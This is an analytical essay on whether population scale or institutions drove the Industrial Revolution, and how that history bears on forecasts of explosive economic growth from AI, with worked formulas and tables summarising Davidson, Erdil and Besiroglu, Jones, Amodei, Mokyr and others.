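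Gragnolati and Nuvolari suggest that inventors learned from their neighbors' trials and errors. Among engine and textile patents in the 1840s, this effect operated mainly within each industry. They also tested whether inventors gathered around their most important peers, the 5 percent whose patents later publications mentioned most often, and found a clear effect mainly in the late eighteenth century. Contact with many ordinary inventors seems to have mattered at least as much as contact with famous ones.

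Clustering is hard to distinguish from unmeasured local advantages. If Birmingham's metalworkers made invention easier for everyone in the area, inventors would have concentrated there even if they never spoke to one another. Part of the rise in clustering over time may also come from the growing number of patents. In one of Gragnolati and Nuvolari's hypothetical examples, multiplying the number of inventors in every place by the same factor makes clustering appear stronger.

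Even if inventors did learn from one another, the result supports only a modified version of the scale explanation, in which the number of minds working on similar problems nearby is what matters. A county could gain more from a thousand engineers in contact with one another than from a much larger population of farm laborers. In the tests of competition between English cities, a larger market likewise did not bring more patents once the researchers accounted for the number of people in neighboring cities.

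### Why local comparisons cannot explain Europe's advance

The success of a place depends partly on its own conditions and partly on what it shares with its neighbors. A simple equation separates the two:

log(industryᵢₜ) = Fₜ + β · xᵢ

Fₜ is whatever all the places share at time t, such as the known techniques, and xᵢ is a local condition, such as the supply of mechanics. Subtracting one place from another removes Fₜ:

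log(industry₁ₜ) − log(industry₂ₜ) = β · (x₁ − x₂)

Suppose skilled mechanics always give Lancashire twice as many mills as Wiltshire. As techniques improve, Lancashire goes from 2 mills to 200 and Wiltshire from 1 to 100. Skill explains the twofold gap on both dates but none of the hundredfold growth.

The scale explanation is mainly about F, so a weak effect of local population is only weak evidence against it. The same problem affects explanations based on national institutions. Every English county had the same Parliament after 1688, so comparing counties cannot show whether the Glorious Revolution mattered.

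Local effects can also be much larger than the total effect, because places compete. Kelly and colleagues' estimates imply that a county with twice the share of mechanics had about four times the share of men in textiles. Doubling the number of mechanics everywhere would not have quadrupled the English textile industry, since counties competed for many of the same workers and customers.

Mokyr asks whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if Britain had not led it, and notes economic historian Nicholas Crafts's argument that Britain's lead may have been largely due to chance. Local comparisons can show which places were ready to use or improve new machines, but they cannot settle either question, because they assume that somebody had already invented those machines or was about to.

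## Are institutions and culture separate causes or products of scale?

Institutions and culture count against the scale explanation only if they had causes other than population size. If larger populations also tend to develop better laws and more useful habits, then institutions and culture are part of how scale speeds up growth.

### Laws as a kind of technology

Roodman takes this view in the discussion that followed *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Economists usually define technology as whatever determines how much a society produces from given inputs, so the A in Kremer's equations covers laws, organizations and habits as well as ploughs. More people may also mean more societies, which try different arrangements, often by accident, and set examples for one another. Inventions can also prompt new institutions, and Roodman gives the printing press as an example.

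Romer (2010), in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, draws a similar parallel between technologies, which are ideas about how to arrange objects, and rules, which are ideas about how people deal with one another. Both are nonrival, so a country loses nothing when another copies its system of land titles. People also find good rules by trial and error. Free access to fisheries worked well while people fished with their bare hands, but nets let them catch fish faster than the stock could recover. Shorter fishing seasons mostly failed because they rewarded whoever fished fastest. People thought of quotas that fishermen can buy and sell only after several fisheries had collapsed.

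However, the number of people is a poor measure of how many laws a society can test, because farmers can each try a different plough while living under the same land law. The number of independent governments therefore matters more for national laws, as in the states-system explanation.

Roodman's broad definition of technology also makes part of the theory true by definition. If technology includes everything that raises output from given inputs, better technology will always explain higher productivity. The claim that larger populations acquire better institutions, however, could turn out to be false.

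### Do institutions accumulate as inventions do?

Garfinkel thinks institutions and culture mostly follow structural forces rather than building up idea by idea. A parliament, for example, lasts only as long as powerful people tolerate it, whereas a design for a plough remains useful under any ruler.

He also offers a thought experiment about hunter-gatherers. Dividing Kremer's general idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

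growth rate of A = b · L^ψ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, people who know less should progress faster than an equal number who know more, because they still have the easy discoveries ahead of them. Suppose φ is 1/2 and technology in 10,000 BC was a hundredth of today's. Then 8.2 billion hunter-gatherers, on a planet large enough to feed them, would improve their technology ten times as fast as people do now. Garfinkel finds this hard to believe, though he admits that the example stretches the theory unfairly.

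A defender of scale-based theories can answer that scattered bands without writing or roads could not share their discoveries. But then, as with China, the number of people who count toward scale would depend partly on institutions.

North and South Korea got their different institutions from a military division in 1945, for reasons unrelated to scale. Garfinkel notes that South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of its history. The South has only about twice as many people.

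Romer accepts that rules are ideas but thinks they resist change more than technologies do. For example, most Stockholm residents opposed a charge for driving into the city center at busy times, and 52 percent voted for it only after a seven-month trial. By the 1970s, China's income per person was 3 percent of the American level. China began to catch up around 1980, when its government allowed market rules in a few zones such as Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. These rules came from Hong Kong, a much smaller place under British administration, and spread once China's rulers allowed it. China's huge population had not produced the rules or secured their adoption.

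### Which came first?

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for a typical order of events in a database of hundreds of past societies, from early farming villages to large empires. On average, societies first grew in population and territory, then mainly improved their writing, money and records, and then grew in size again. Upper Egypt was near the first of these shifts around 3600 BC and near the second around 2100 BC.

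This pattern suggests that causes run in both directions. A larger society needs better records, and better records make it possible to govern a still larger one. But needing better records did not guarantee that a society would develop them. Nearly all the Old World regions in the data went through the middle stage, while those in the Americas did not consistently do so. Writing and money are also tools of administration, and an empire can have both without rewarding inventors or limiting its ruler.

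In England, too, productivity and merchants' wealth were rising before the reforms of 1688. But Atlantic trade strengthened the crown in Spain, so the effect of growth on institutions depended on the institutions a country already had. Printing likewise helped bring scholars and craftsmen together in Europe but not in China, which had printing centuries earlier.

### Creative people in self-governing cities

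The economists Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini tested whether self-government or prosperity made European cities more creative. They matched 21,906 people who became famous in the arts, scholarship, science or business with the cities where they were born or died between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. They then looked at what happened when a city became a commune, which largely governed itself and protected trade and personal freedoms.

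After a city became a commune, the number of famous people born there per 1,000 residents rose by about a quarter of its average level within the same century. Changes in the city's population did not predict this rate. Neither did skilled workers' wages in the 18 cities with long enough records.

The population result is weaker evidence against the scale explanation than it seems, because Serafinelli and Tabellini, like the study of French subscribers, used a rate per resident. If that rate does not depend on size, a city twice as large still produces twice as many famous people, as Kremer's simple model assumes. The result is evidence against the idea that living in a larger city makes people more creative. Their study also suggests that self-government raised b, research productivity per person.

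Successful merchants might have caused both self-government and a demand for painters. To isolate the effect of self-government, Serafinelli and Tabellini used the share of other cities in the region that were communes, since self-government often spread in regional waves, for example when a local lord died or the emperor and the pope were in conflict. With this method, they estimated that self-government raised the number of famous births by nearly half the average. Some doubt remains because neighboring communes might also have raised famous births through trade, but a quarrel over a lord's succession is a cause of self-government that has little to do with population.

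Self-government could also disappear while the population grew. The share of cities that were communes peaked around 1500. Many Italian cities had handed power to a strongman by then, sometimes because of outside threats. The share did not return to its peak between 1500 and 1750, even though Europe's population nearly doubled. Some cities counted as losses, however, kept part of their old freedoms.

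Most of these famous people did not build machines, and northern Italy, where communes first flourished, did not industrialize first. In England, the self-governing royal boroughs were slower to adopt steam engines. Freedom for artists and scholars may therefore require different institutions from freedom to replace workers with machines.

### One draw from a lottery

In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975) argues that it is unsound to start from the fact that Britain industrialized first and look for whatever made it superior, as many accounts do. He published the final version of the argument in 1977.

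If a box holds 60 French tickets and 40 British ones, Britain still wins a single random draw 40 percent of the time. An observer who sees only a British win cannot tell whether Britain had 40 tickets or 60. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the win raises the probability that Britain had 60 only from 50 to 60 percent. The win is therefore weak evidence about the odds, although Crafts thinks it reveals nothing about them.

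His own example is the 1932–33 FA Cup football match in which Walsall, a minor club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0. Nobody would conclude from that result that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

With many industrial revolutions, historians could estimate an equation such as:

date of the decisive inventions = a + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + e

Each x is a possible cause, such as patents or high wages, each c measures the effect of one cause, and e is chance. But nobody can estimate the effects of several causes from one event. Some of the English features that historians praise may even have delayed the inventions.

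France was also a plausible winner. Crafts reproduces these figures from the economist Walt Rostow:

| | Britain, 1700 | Britain, 1780 | France, 1700 | France, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 6.9 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 |
| Town population (millions) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Foreign trade (£ million) | 13 | 23 | 9 | 22 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 15 | 60 | 22 | 135 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 1.1 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 11 |
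| Income per person (1700 = 100) | 100 | 129 | 100 | 127 |

French inventors also came close to Hargreaves's spinning machine at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But the last row compares growth, not levels, and Britain may have been richer throughout.

Crafts adds that early luck can compound, because one decisive invention makes others more likely. Britain's clear lead in 1790 therefore does not show that in 1740 it was the country most likely to pull ahead.

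### How likely was Britain to be first?

One way around the problem is to simulate the event many times. In *Why England?*, Voigtländer and Voth (2006) built a model in which good and bad harvests make incomes fluctuate. When incomes are high, people buy more manufactured goods, and manufacturers improve their equipment as they use more of it. Late marriage already kept English incomes high, so a run of good years was more likely to start lasting growth. France industrialized faster than Britain in fewer than a quarter of the simulations, and eighteenth-century China had a minimal chance of escaping the Malthusian economy.

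These odds are only as reliable as the model. Voigtländer and Voth fitted it to the English economy of 1700 and its transition up to 1850, so they assume that other countries would have industrialized the way England did. They also deliberately gave larger countries no automatic advantage, so the simulations cannot test the scale explanation.

Crafts later moved some way towards the view that Britain had better prospects. In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (1995), he accepted that growth theory would easily identify more potential in Britain than in France, but he still found the timing of the acceleration hard to explain and treated the major inventions as shocks from outside the economy.

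Crafts's argument weakens institutional accounts that treat Britain's industrializing first as proof that its laws were better. It applies much less to evidence from many places, such as the German counties where French armies imposed reforms. It also partly defends the scale explanation, since Britain could have come first by chance even though France had nearly three times as many people.

If everyone alive in 1750 had been equally likely to start the Industrial Revolution, the chance of it starting in England would have been less than 1 percent. But the world contained more than a hundred groups as large as England's population, and it had to start in one of them. A historian who singles out England in hindsight therefore needs evidence from before the first machines that its people were unusually likely to invent them.

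### Why somewhere, and why Britain?

Crafts separates the question of why England was first from the question of why an industrial revolution happened in the eighteenth century. A simple model shows how the two can have different answers. Let country i have a yearly chance hᵢ of starting an industrial revolution, equal to its population times its research productivity per person:

hᵢ = bᵢ · Lᵢ

If H is the sum of these chances over all countries, the average wait for the first takeoff is about 1/H years, and the chance that country i is first is hᵢ/H. The table applies this to ten countries.

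| | Yearly chance in country A | Yearly chance in each other country | Average wait | Chance that A is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical countries | 0.5% | 0.5% | 20 years | 10% |
| Every population doubles | 1% | 1% | 10 years | 10% |
| Only A becomes five times as inventive | 2.5% | 0.5% | 14 years | 36% |

Doubling every country's population brings the takeoff forward without changing which country is likely to lead, whereas better institutions in one country bring it forward and also make that country the most likely leader. Scale can therefore explain why a takeoff somewhere became increasingly likely, while institutions, culture or coal explain where it happened and much of its timing.

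This compromise assumes that institutions multiply the effect of population size. If institutions must instead pass a threshold before growth can begin, a larger population helps only if it forms more separate societies, any one of which might pass it.

Even where scale makes a takeoff likely, it may be of little help in predicting which century it happens in. Christiano roughly guessed, without checking, that a prediction of the date made in AD 1000 using Roodman's model would have had a standard deviation of 500 to 1,000 years. Garfinkel finds it very plausible that the Industrial Revolution would have come much later if the Americas had not existed.

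### Evidence that would contradict the compromise

Better population data could undermine the case for scale. If the data showed that growth did not speed up between the spread of farming and 1500, even as the population multiplied, we would have little sign that a takeoff was becoming more likely. More cases like China after 1400, where a large and connected population grew without a matching flow of new techniques, would also weaken the case for scale.

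The compromise would also fail if a takeoff required a rare institution that arose only once, by accident, for reasons unrelated to population. Without that accident, population growth might only have produced more poor farmers. Evidence that a region with little European influence was approaching sustained growth on its own would count against this possibility, but most historians do not see such evidence in Qing China.

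Institutions would not be a separate cause of growth if reforms consistently followed growth and had no effect when outsiders imposed them, but the German evidence suggests otherwise. Institutions would also not be a separate cause if different societies reliably developed better ones as their populations grew, because scale would then explain the institutions too. Korea's division and the decline of Europe's communes are hard to reconcile with such a close link between population and institutions.

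## How AI growth forecasts use this history

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up economic growth use the history of growth in two ways. Some extrapolate that growth may accelerate again because it has accelerated before. Others argue from what caused the acceleration. In their view, extra output fed more people, whose ideas raised output further. If AI can replace workers, extra output can pay for more AI, and the loop can start again.

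*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), an Open Philanthropy report, sets out both arguments, and much of the later debate started from it.

### Extrapolating from past growth

In the figures Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, a third would take even less time and bring growth to 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth.

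Roodman's model, fitted to all the data since 10,000 BC, gives 2043 as the median year in which explosive growth begins. But it also implies growth of about 7 percent by 2020, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson therefore built a variant that starts from actual recent growth. Each time output rises by 60 percent, the variant picks a past change in the growth rate at random, favoring recent ones, and applies it again. He then fitted both models to shorter periods.

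| Data | Roodman's exponent B | Median year, Roodman's model | Median year, Davidson's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 2020 | 0.55 | 2043 | 2093 |
| 10,000 BC to 1600 | 0.18 | 2951 | 2166 |
| 1800 to 2020 | 0.03 | 2213 | 2302 |

Neither model predicts explosive growth this century unless the data include the transition between 1600 and 1800. The results for shorter periods are also fragile. Starting the early data in 5000 BC instead of 10,000 BC raises B from 0.18 to 0.50, and Roodman's model fits the data after 1800 poorly.

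Davidson does not rely on these dates. He trusts such models only if AI can replace workers, because the demographic transition broke the link between output and population.

People who doubt explosive growth also extrapolate, but from a shorter period. Several economists who took part in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Davidson answers that the same reasoning in 1750 would have ruled out 3 percent growth. A lack of precedent is therefore not decisive, but that is no reason to expect 30 percent growth.

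### If the Industrial Revolution was a phase change

Davidson agrees with Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of his work, that a phase change is plausible. He counts Kremer's isolated regions as evidence for a long acceleration and the failure of Roodman's model for the nineteenth century as evidence for a step. Overall, he thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably played an important role, alongside structural changes around the Industrial Revolution.

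Davidson also argues that a phase change would not rule out explosive growth, because anyone who accepts that the growth rate has stepped up in the past has to explain why it won't do so again. Hanson tentatively predicted from the earlier steps that another would come by 2100, after which the economy would double every two weeks or faster. Davidson thinks there have been too few steps to reveal a pattern.

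If only farming and industry count, there have been two steps in about 12,000 years, or one every 60 centuries. That record alone gives little reason to expect another this century. A forecaster who accepts the phase-change account therefore needs a specific reason to think AI will cause the next step, and the structural argument is meant to supply one.

### What changes when output can buy labor

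Economists call an input accumulable if extra output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because a firm can spend its earnings on more of them. Labor was accumulable when more food led to more people, and it would be again if firms could buy AI systems that do the work of people.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a simple equation to show why this matters:

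Y = A · K^β

Here Y is output, A is technology and K stands for everything that output can buy. The exponent β measures how much production depends on those inputs rather than on fixed ones such as land. In the long run, each 1 percent increase in research effort raises A by r percent, where r = ψ/(1−φ) in the notation of Kremer's general model. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on American data showing that ideas are becoming much harder to find. Doubling both K and research effort then multiplies output by 2^(β + r).

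| What output can buy | β | β + r | Output after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 0.3 | 0.62 | 1.54 times |
| Machines and AI workers, but fixed inputs still matter | 0.8 | 1.12 | 2.17 times |
| Machines and AI workers, with no fixed inputs | 1.0 | 1.32 | 2.50 times |

In the first row, doubling the inputs less than doubles output, so the loop weakens each time. Even this row assumes that research effort can double, which is optimistic when the researchers are people. In the last row, each unit of input produces 25 percent more than before. If people reinvest the same share of output, inputs then grow about 25 percent faster, and the next doubling comes sooner.

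Growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. It would not accelerate if land, energy or tasks that only people can do accounted for more than about a third of production.

All of these numbers come from the twentieth century or later. Preindustrial history matters to the argument because it may be the one case in which labor could accumulate and growth sped up.

### How much Erdil and Besiroglu rely on history

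Erdil and Besiroglu treat increasing returns as the first of three arguments for explosive growth. They support it with three observations: growth accelerated in the Malthusian era, it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed in the twentieth century, and the fastest long-run growth has roughly matched the fastest population growth. Only the first observation depends on preindustrial data.

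Their second argument requires no new ideas at all. Suppose technology stands still, but investors can buy AI workers as productive as the average American worker. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of each AI worker, in dollars, is below:

150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. From an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, people would need to save about 20 percent of output. If they saved only 10 percent, an AI worker would have to cost less than about $5,600. The calculation assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency and that every AI worker can find useful work.

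The third argument is that automating many tasks in a short time would cause a burst of growth, which might be temporary.

They accept that institutions may have mattered more in history than their models imply, and that this should lower confidence that more workers alone would bring explosive growth. But they find the basic argument persuasive even if it describes the past badly. This is a reasonable answer about returns to scale, since the arithmetic does not depend on what happened in 1750, but a weaker one to the claim that institutions stop people from using inventions, because the arithmetic assumes that people use them.

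They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that it would generally require lasting cooperation among governments, because the rewards for using AI are large and the cost of training it keeps falling. The history of the gig mill supports this view, since one county's ban failed once another county used the machine. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

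### England's escape from dependence on land

Growth came to depend less on scarce land, and the same could happen with labor. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post about AI and the economy, draws on the published 2025 version of Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's research. After 1750, England's population, wages and capital all grew quickly on the same amount of land. If production had depended on land as much as before, rents should have soared, but they stayed almost flat.

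For example, suppose landowners receive 40 of every 100 units of output, and output then triples. If land's share stays the same, rents rise from 40 to 120. If rents stay at 40, land's share falls from 40 percent to about 13 percent. The post attributes the fall in England to coal and steam power.

The post concludes that this change would have been enough to produce the takeoff even without other productivity growth. It suggests that labor may now limit growth as land once did. If AI did most of the economy's work, and few people were needed to build and run it, output would no longer depend on population size.

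This reading supports the structural argument without assuming that more people produce more ideas, so someone who credits Parliament, high wages or the Enlightenment with the steam engine can accept it. But it is relevant only to β, the dependence on inputs that people can buy more of, and not to r, the payoff to research.

The comparison is imperfect. Labor has many more uses than farmland, and workers' share of income had not fallen much when the post appeared in the 2020s. Its author knew of no serious estimate of how much labor the whole AI supply chain requires. English growth also remained slow during the Industrial Revolution, so an economy can escape an old limit without growing at close to 30 percent. In the post's own forecast, growth depends on buildings, power plants and other capital that takes time to accumulate.

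### Benjamin Jones's objections

Davidson asked several economists to review his work. One of them, Benjamin Jones, wrote in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* that he thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. He is not the Charles Jones who devised the innovation share.

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated greatly, whether gradually or suddenly, but he thinks ratios of growth rates are misleading. A rise from 0.3 to 3 percent is tenfold, but if the earlier rate was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold. In either case growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and a rise of nearly 30 points has no precedent. Davidson conceded that the ratio depends on uncertain ancient growth rates, but he still thought it wrong to dismiss 30 percent growth out of hand.

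They also disagreed about how much AI could achieve if it did only some tasks. Farming fell from about half of American output to a few percent as it became more productive, so further improvements in farming now add little to the total. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. A standard formula shows why the answers differ so much. If a share f of tasks becomes free and workers stay in their old tasks, output rises by a factor of:

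(1/(1−f))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity σ measures how well an abundance of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When f is one half, Davidson's σ of 2/3 multiplies output by 4, while a σ of about 0.37 gives Jones's 50 percent increase. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation in which replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, raises output by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2. History before 1800 provides little evidence about which value is right.

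Jones's other main objection is that institutions can block the use of new technology. Pilots and airlines would resist a technology that made airplanes worthless, and most people already live in countries that fail to use the best existing technology, often because of bad government. Davidson answered that one region willing to automate would be enough, because others would copy it or fall behind. Mokyr reasons the same way about Europe's competing states.

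Davidson later acknowledged that two reviewers thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. People disagree even when they assume very capable AI. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI automates most human tasks, and the other put it at 10 to 20 percent.

### The case from AI research in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts rely less on ancient population figures and more on measurements of AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. In this account, once the AI and human totals are similar in size, the combined total will grow much faster, enough for a century of technological progress in under ten years.

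Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which modeled growth becomes infinite. Unautomated tasks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough.

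Researchers disagree about which kind of automation matters most. In a review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, but automating research might not.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares more efficient AI to population growth, because the same computers can then run more artificial researchers. But if people must still do some research tasks, even unlimited computing power can raise research capacity only to:

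L / (1−a)^(1/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one half and AI can do 90 percent of them, research output can't exceed 100 times what the human researchers could produce alone, however cheap AI becomes to run. Research can keep accelerating only if AI becomes both cheaper to run and able to do more of the tasks.

The condition that Davidson treated as a distant possibility in 2021 is now much closer. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it and is on track to do most of their research and development within a few years.

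### Which forecasts weaken if the scale explanation is false

If population did not drive a long acceleration in world output, forecasts that extend the output curve lose most of their support. There is then no reason to expect the curve to continue, and a median date such as 2043 means very little.

Davidson's own forecast falls less when idea-based theories get less weight. In 2021 he gave a 45 percent chance that AI able to do any remote job would arrive by 2080. He put 80 percent weight on theories in which ideas drive growth. He raised this figure to 90 percent because other theories can also imply explosive growth, then lowered it back to 80 because all the models might fail in such new conditions. He also allowed a 25 percent chance that an unexpected obstacle would prevent explosive growth. Multiplying 45 percent by 80 percent and by the 75 percent chance of no such obstacle gives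 27 percent, and his stated overall estimate was about 30. The table repeats his steps with less weight on idea-based theories, assuming as he did that half of the remaining weight also points to explosive growth.

| Weight on idea-based theories | Chance that such AI tends to cause explosive growth | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (Davidson's) | 80% | 27% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% |
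| 0% | 40% | 14% |

Halving the weight cuts Davidson's forecast by a quarter, and removing it cuts the forecast by half. The smaller cut seems more reasonable, because Davidson also bases the weight on growth since 1900, and that evidence would hold even if the scale explanation of earlier history were wrong. His 45 percent now looks too low, but raising it would increase every row by the same proportion.

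Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation that assumes no new ideas does not change. The forecasts based on AI research barely change, because they depend on how hard ideas are to find now. But these forecasts mainly predict how fast AI could make discoveries, and they must also assume that people will be able to use those discoveries.

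## What each explanation implies when AI supplies the extra minds

AI could increase the number of research minds far faster than any human population ever grew. Each historical explanation implies a different limit on what those minds would achieve. The historians mostly wrote about spinners, guilds and kings, so applying their explanations to AI takes some inference.

### A thousand times as many minds

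In Jones's equation, the flow of new ideas is proportional to (πL)^λ, where π is the innovation share. As an illustration, suppose AI supplies a thousand times as many research minds, each as capable as a human researcher. If λ is 3/4, the value Jones chose to allow for duplicated effort, the flow of ideas rises by a factor of 1,000^(3/4), or about 178. If the innovation share also falls to a tenth of its earlier level because inventing pays less, the flow rises by a factor of 100^(3/4), or about 32.

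The result is very different if ideas also need something that cannot grow, such as clinical trials or official approvals. Let M be the number of minds and G the amount of this other input, both equal to 1 at the start. The output of usable ideas could then be:

2 / (1/M + 1/G)

With M at 1,000 and G still at 1, output is 1.998. No number of minds could quite double it.

The table shows how the stock of ideas would grow if it had been growing by 1 percent a year and φ, the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, were 1/2.

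| | Flow of new ideas at first (before AI = 1) | Stock of ideas after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra minds | 1 | 1.1 |
| A thousand times as many minds | 178 | 98 |
| The same, with a tenfold fall in the innovation share | 32 | 6.7 |
| A thousand times as many minds, with a fixed input | just under 2 | 1.2 |

Even in the second row, the annual growth rate falls from 178 percent to 18 percent after ten years, because each further 1 percent of progress takes more work while the number of minds stays the same.

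Expanding G also becomes more valuable as minds become more abundant. Doubling G raises output by a third when M is 1, but nearly doubles it when M is 1,000. The ceiling on output depends on minds being a poor substitute for G. If output were instead the square root of M × G, a thousandfold increase in minds would multiply it by about 32, and adding more minds would keep raising it without limit.

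### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, summarizes Amodei's forecast that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. In February 2026 Amodei was 90 percent confident that they would exist within ten years. By June he thought they were likely if AI kept improving with computing power for only another year or two (Amodei 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

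Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations can change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, not as proof that AI will achieve little.

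They cite predictions of a compressed century as examples of a view that often ignores such obstacles. This is only partly fair to Amodei, whose essay discusses the obstacles. In an excerpt from Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to air force pilots, who are of little use without planes. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, highlights his remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

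Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up for biology, far less than 178-fold. In the formula with a fixed input, a thousand times as many minds would produce that speed-up only if G rose about fivefold. On this reading, the two sides disagree less about how clever AI will be than about whether people can run trials, build laboratories and approve results several times as fast as they do now.

### Rewards and vested interests

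AI systems that could study a product and design a rival version within days would shorten the kind of head start that rewarded many inventors of the Industrial Revolution. That could discourage innovation, though this is an inference from the history. A strong counterargument is that a small reward can pay for research that costs little. In Jones's equation, the innovation share would have to fall a thousandfold to cancel out a thousandfold increase in minds.

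FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from an American think tank, applies the institutional explanation to AI. When people move from poor countries to the United States, they immediately close at least 40 percent of the wage gap with Americans. The essay concludes that technology and institutions, rather than the supply of workers or their education, mainly determine how rich a country is, and it doubts that AI workers could sustain 30 percent growth. The evidence about migrants suggests that the same person produces more in a better setting. But it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from good laws and how much from good technology, and AI might supply much of the technology.

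Vested interests could do more damage than weak rewards. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. These barriers seem to resemble the guilds' resistance in Desmet and colleagues' model. If competition passes most of the savings on to passengers and clients, the companies that sell the AI may not earn enough to compensate drivers and lawyers, who would then have a strong reason to keep resisting. Governments could compensate them from taxes instead.

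### Cheap minds and the motive to save labor

Cheap AI labor could weaken the incentive to invent that Allen attributes to high British wages. Suppose an invention costs $1 million to develop and would save 1,000 firms $2,000 each in office work. The total saving of $2 million justifies the cost. If AI makes office work 90 percent cheaper, the invention saves only $200,000 in total, too little to justify developing it.

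But AI would also make inventing cheaper. If it cut the cost of development to $10,000, the invention would be worthwhile again. So cheap AI labor could speed up or slow down labor-saving invention, depending on whether the cost of research or the value of the labor saved falls further. We can learn little about this from Allen's spinning jenny, because cheap labor in Bengal did not make it cheaper to develop machines.

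Induced innovation would also shift towards whatever remained expensive, such as energy, computer chips or manual work. This is another inference, but some economists already expect a shortage of workers to encourage invention. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu says automation is valuable when it responds to scarce labor, and thinks manual workers in particular may become scarce. In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), Mokyr also worries about a shortage of workers rather than jobs, because populations are aging.

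Acemoglu does not think prices alone determine the outcome. When Japanese and South Korean car makers brought in robots, they also redesigned jobs to give workers new tasks. American companies using much the same machines did not, so companies evidently have some choice about what workers do.

### Openness and practical skill

Mokyr told Aventine that he was optimistic about AI but that predicting its effects so early would be "rash and irresponsible", like asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. He said that AI was "not going to create abundance", but he hoped it would stop living standards from falling as societies dealt with climate change, aging and public debt. In the closing passage of his Nobel lecture, which Conversable Economist quotes, he is confident that people can generate the knowledge they need but sees no guarantee that institutions will respond in time.

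Cpwalker's essay applies Mokyr's theory to AI in more detail. It argues that faster discovery will keep leading to further discoveries only if researchers share data, report failures and stay in contact with people who use their results. One study it cites found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused all of the increase in papers.

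A narrower range of topics probably means more duplicated effort, which would lower λ. If λ fell from 3/4 to 1/2, a thousand times as many minds would produce 32 times as many ideas instead of 178. A tenfold fall in the innovation share would cause the same loss.

On the other hand, AI could greatly reduce what Mokyr calls access costs, because a mechanic can ask a chatbot about a problem without knowing which book contains the answer. This would make existing knowledge more useful even if AI discovered nothing. Mokyr's emphasis on mechanics also suggests, again by inference, that AI will need technicians and robots to build, test and repair what it designs. If technicians and robots stay scarce, the shortage could limit everything else.

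### Competition between states

When Aventine asked Mokyr about cuts to American science funding, he answered that innovation would move elsewhere, primarily to China. He said progress might slow a little during the move but would not stop, as long as no single government controlled the whole world. He was talking about science in general, but if the same applies to AI, a country that banned AI-designed drugs would mostly delay treatment for its own patients, and other countries could go on testing and using the drugs.

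Competition between countries works best against limits that governments choose, and can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Competition would also help less if only a few countries had access to the best AI systems, since those few could agree on restrictions more easily than Europe's many states could.

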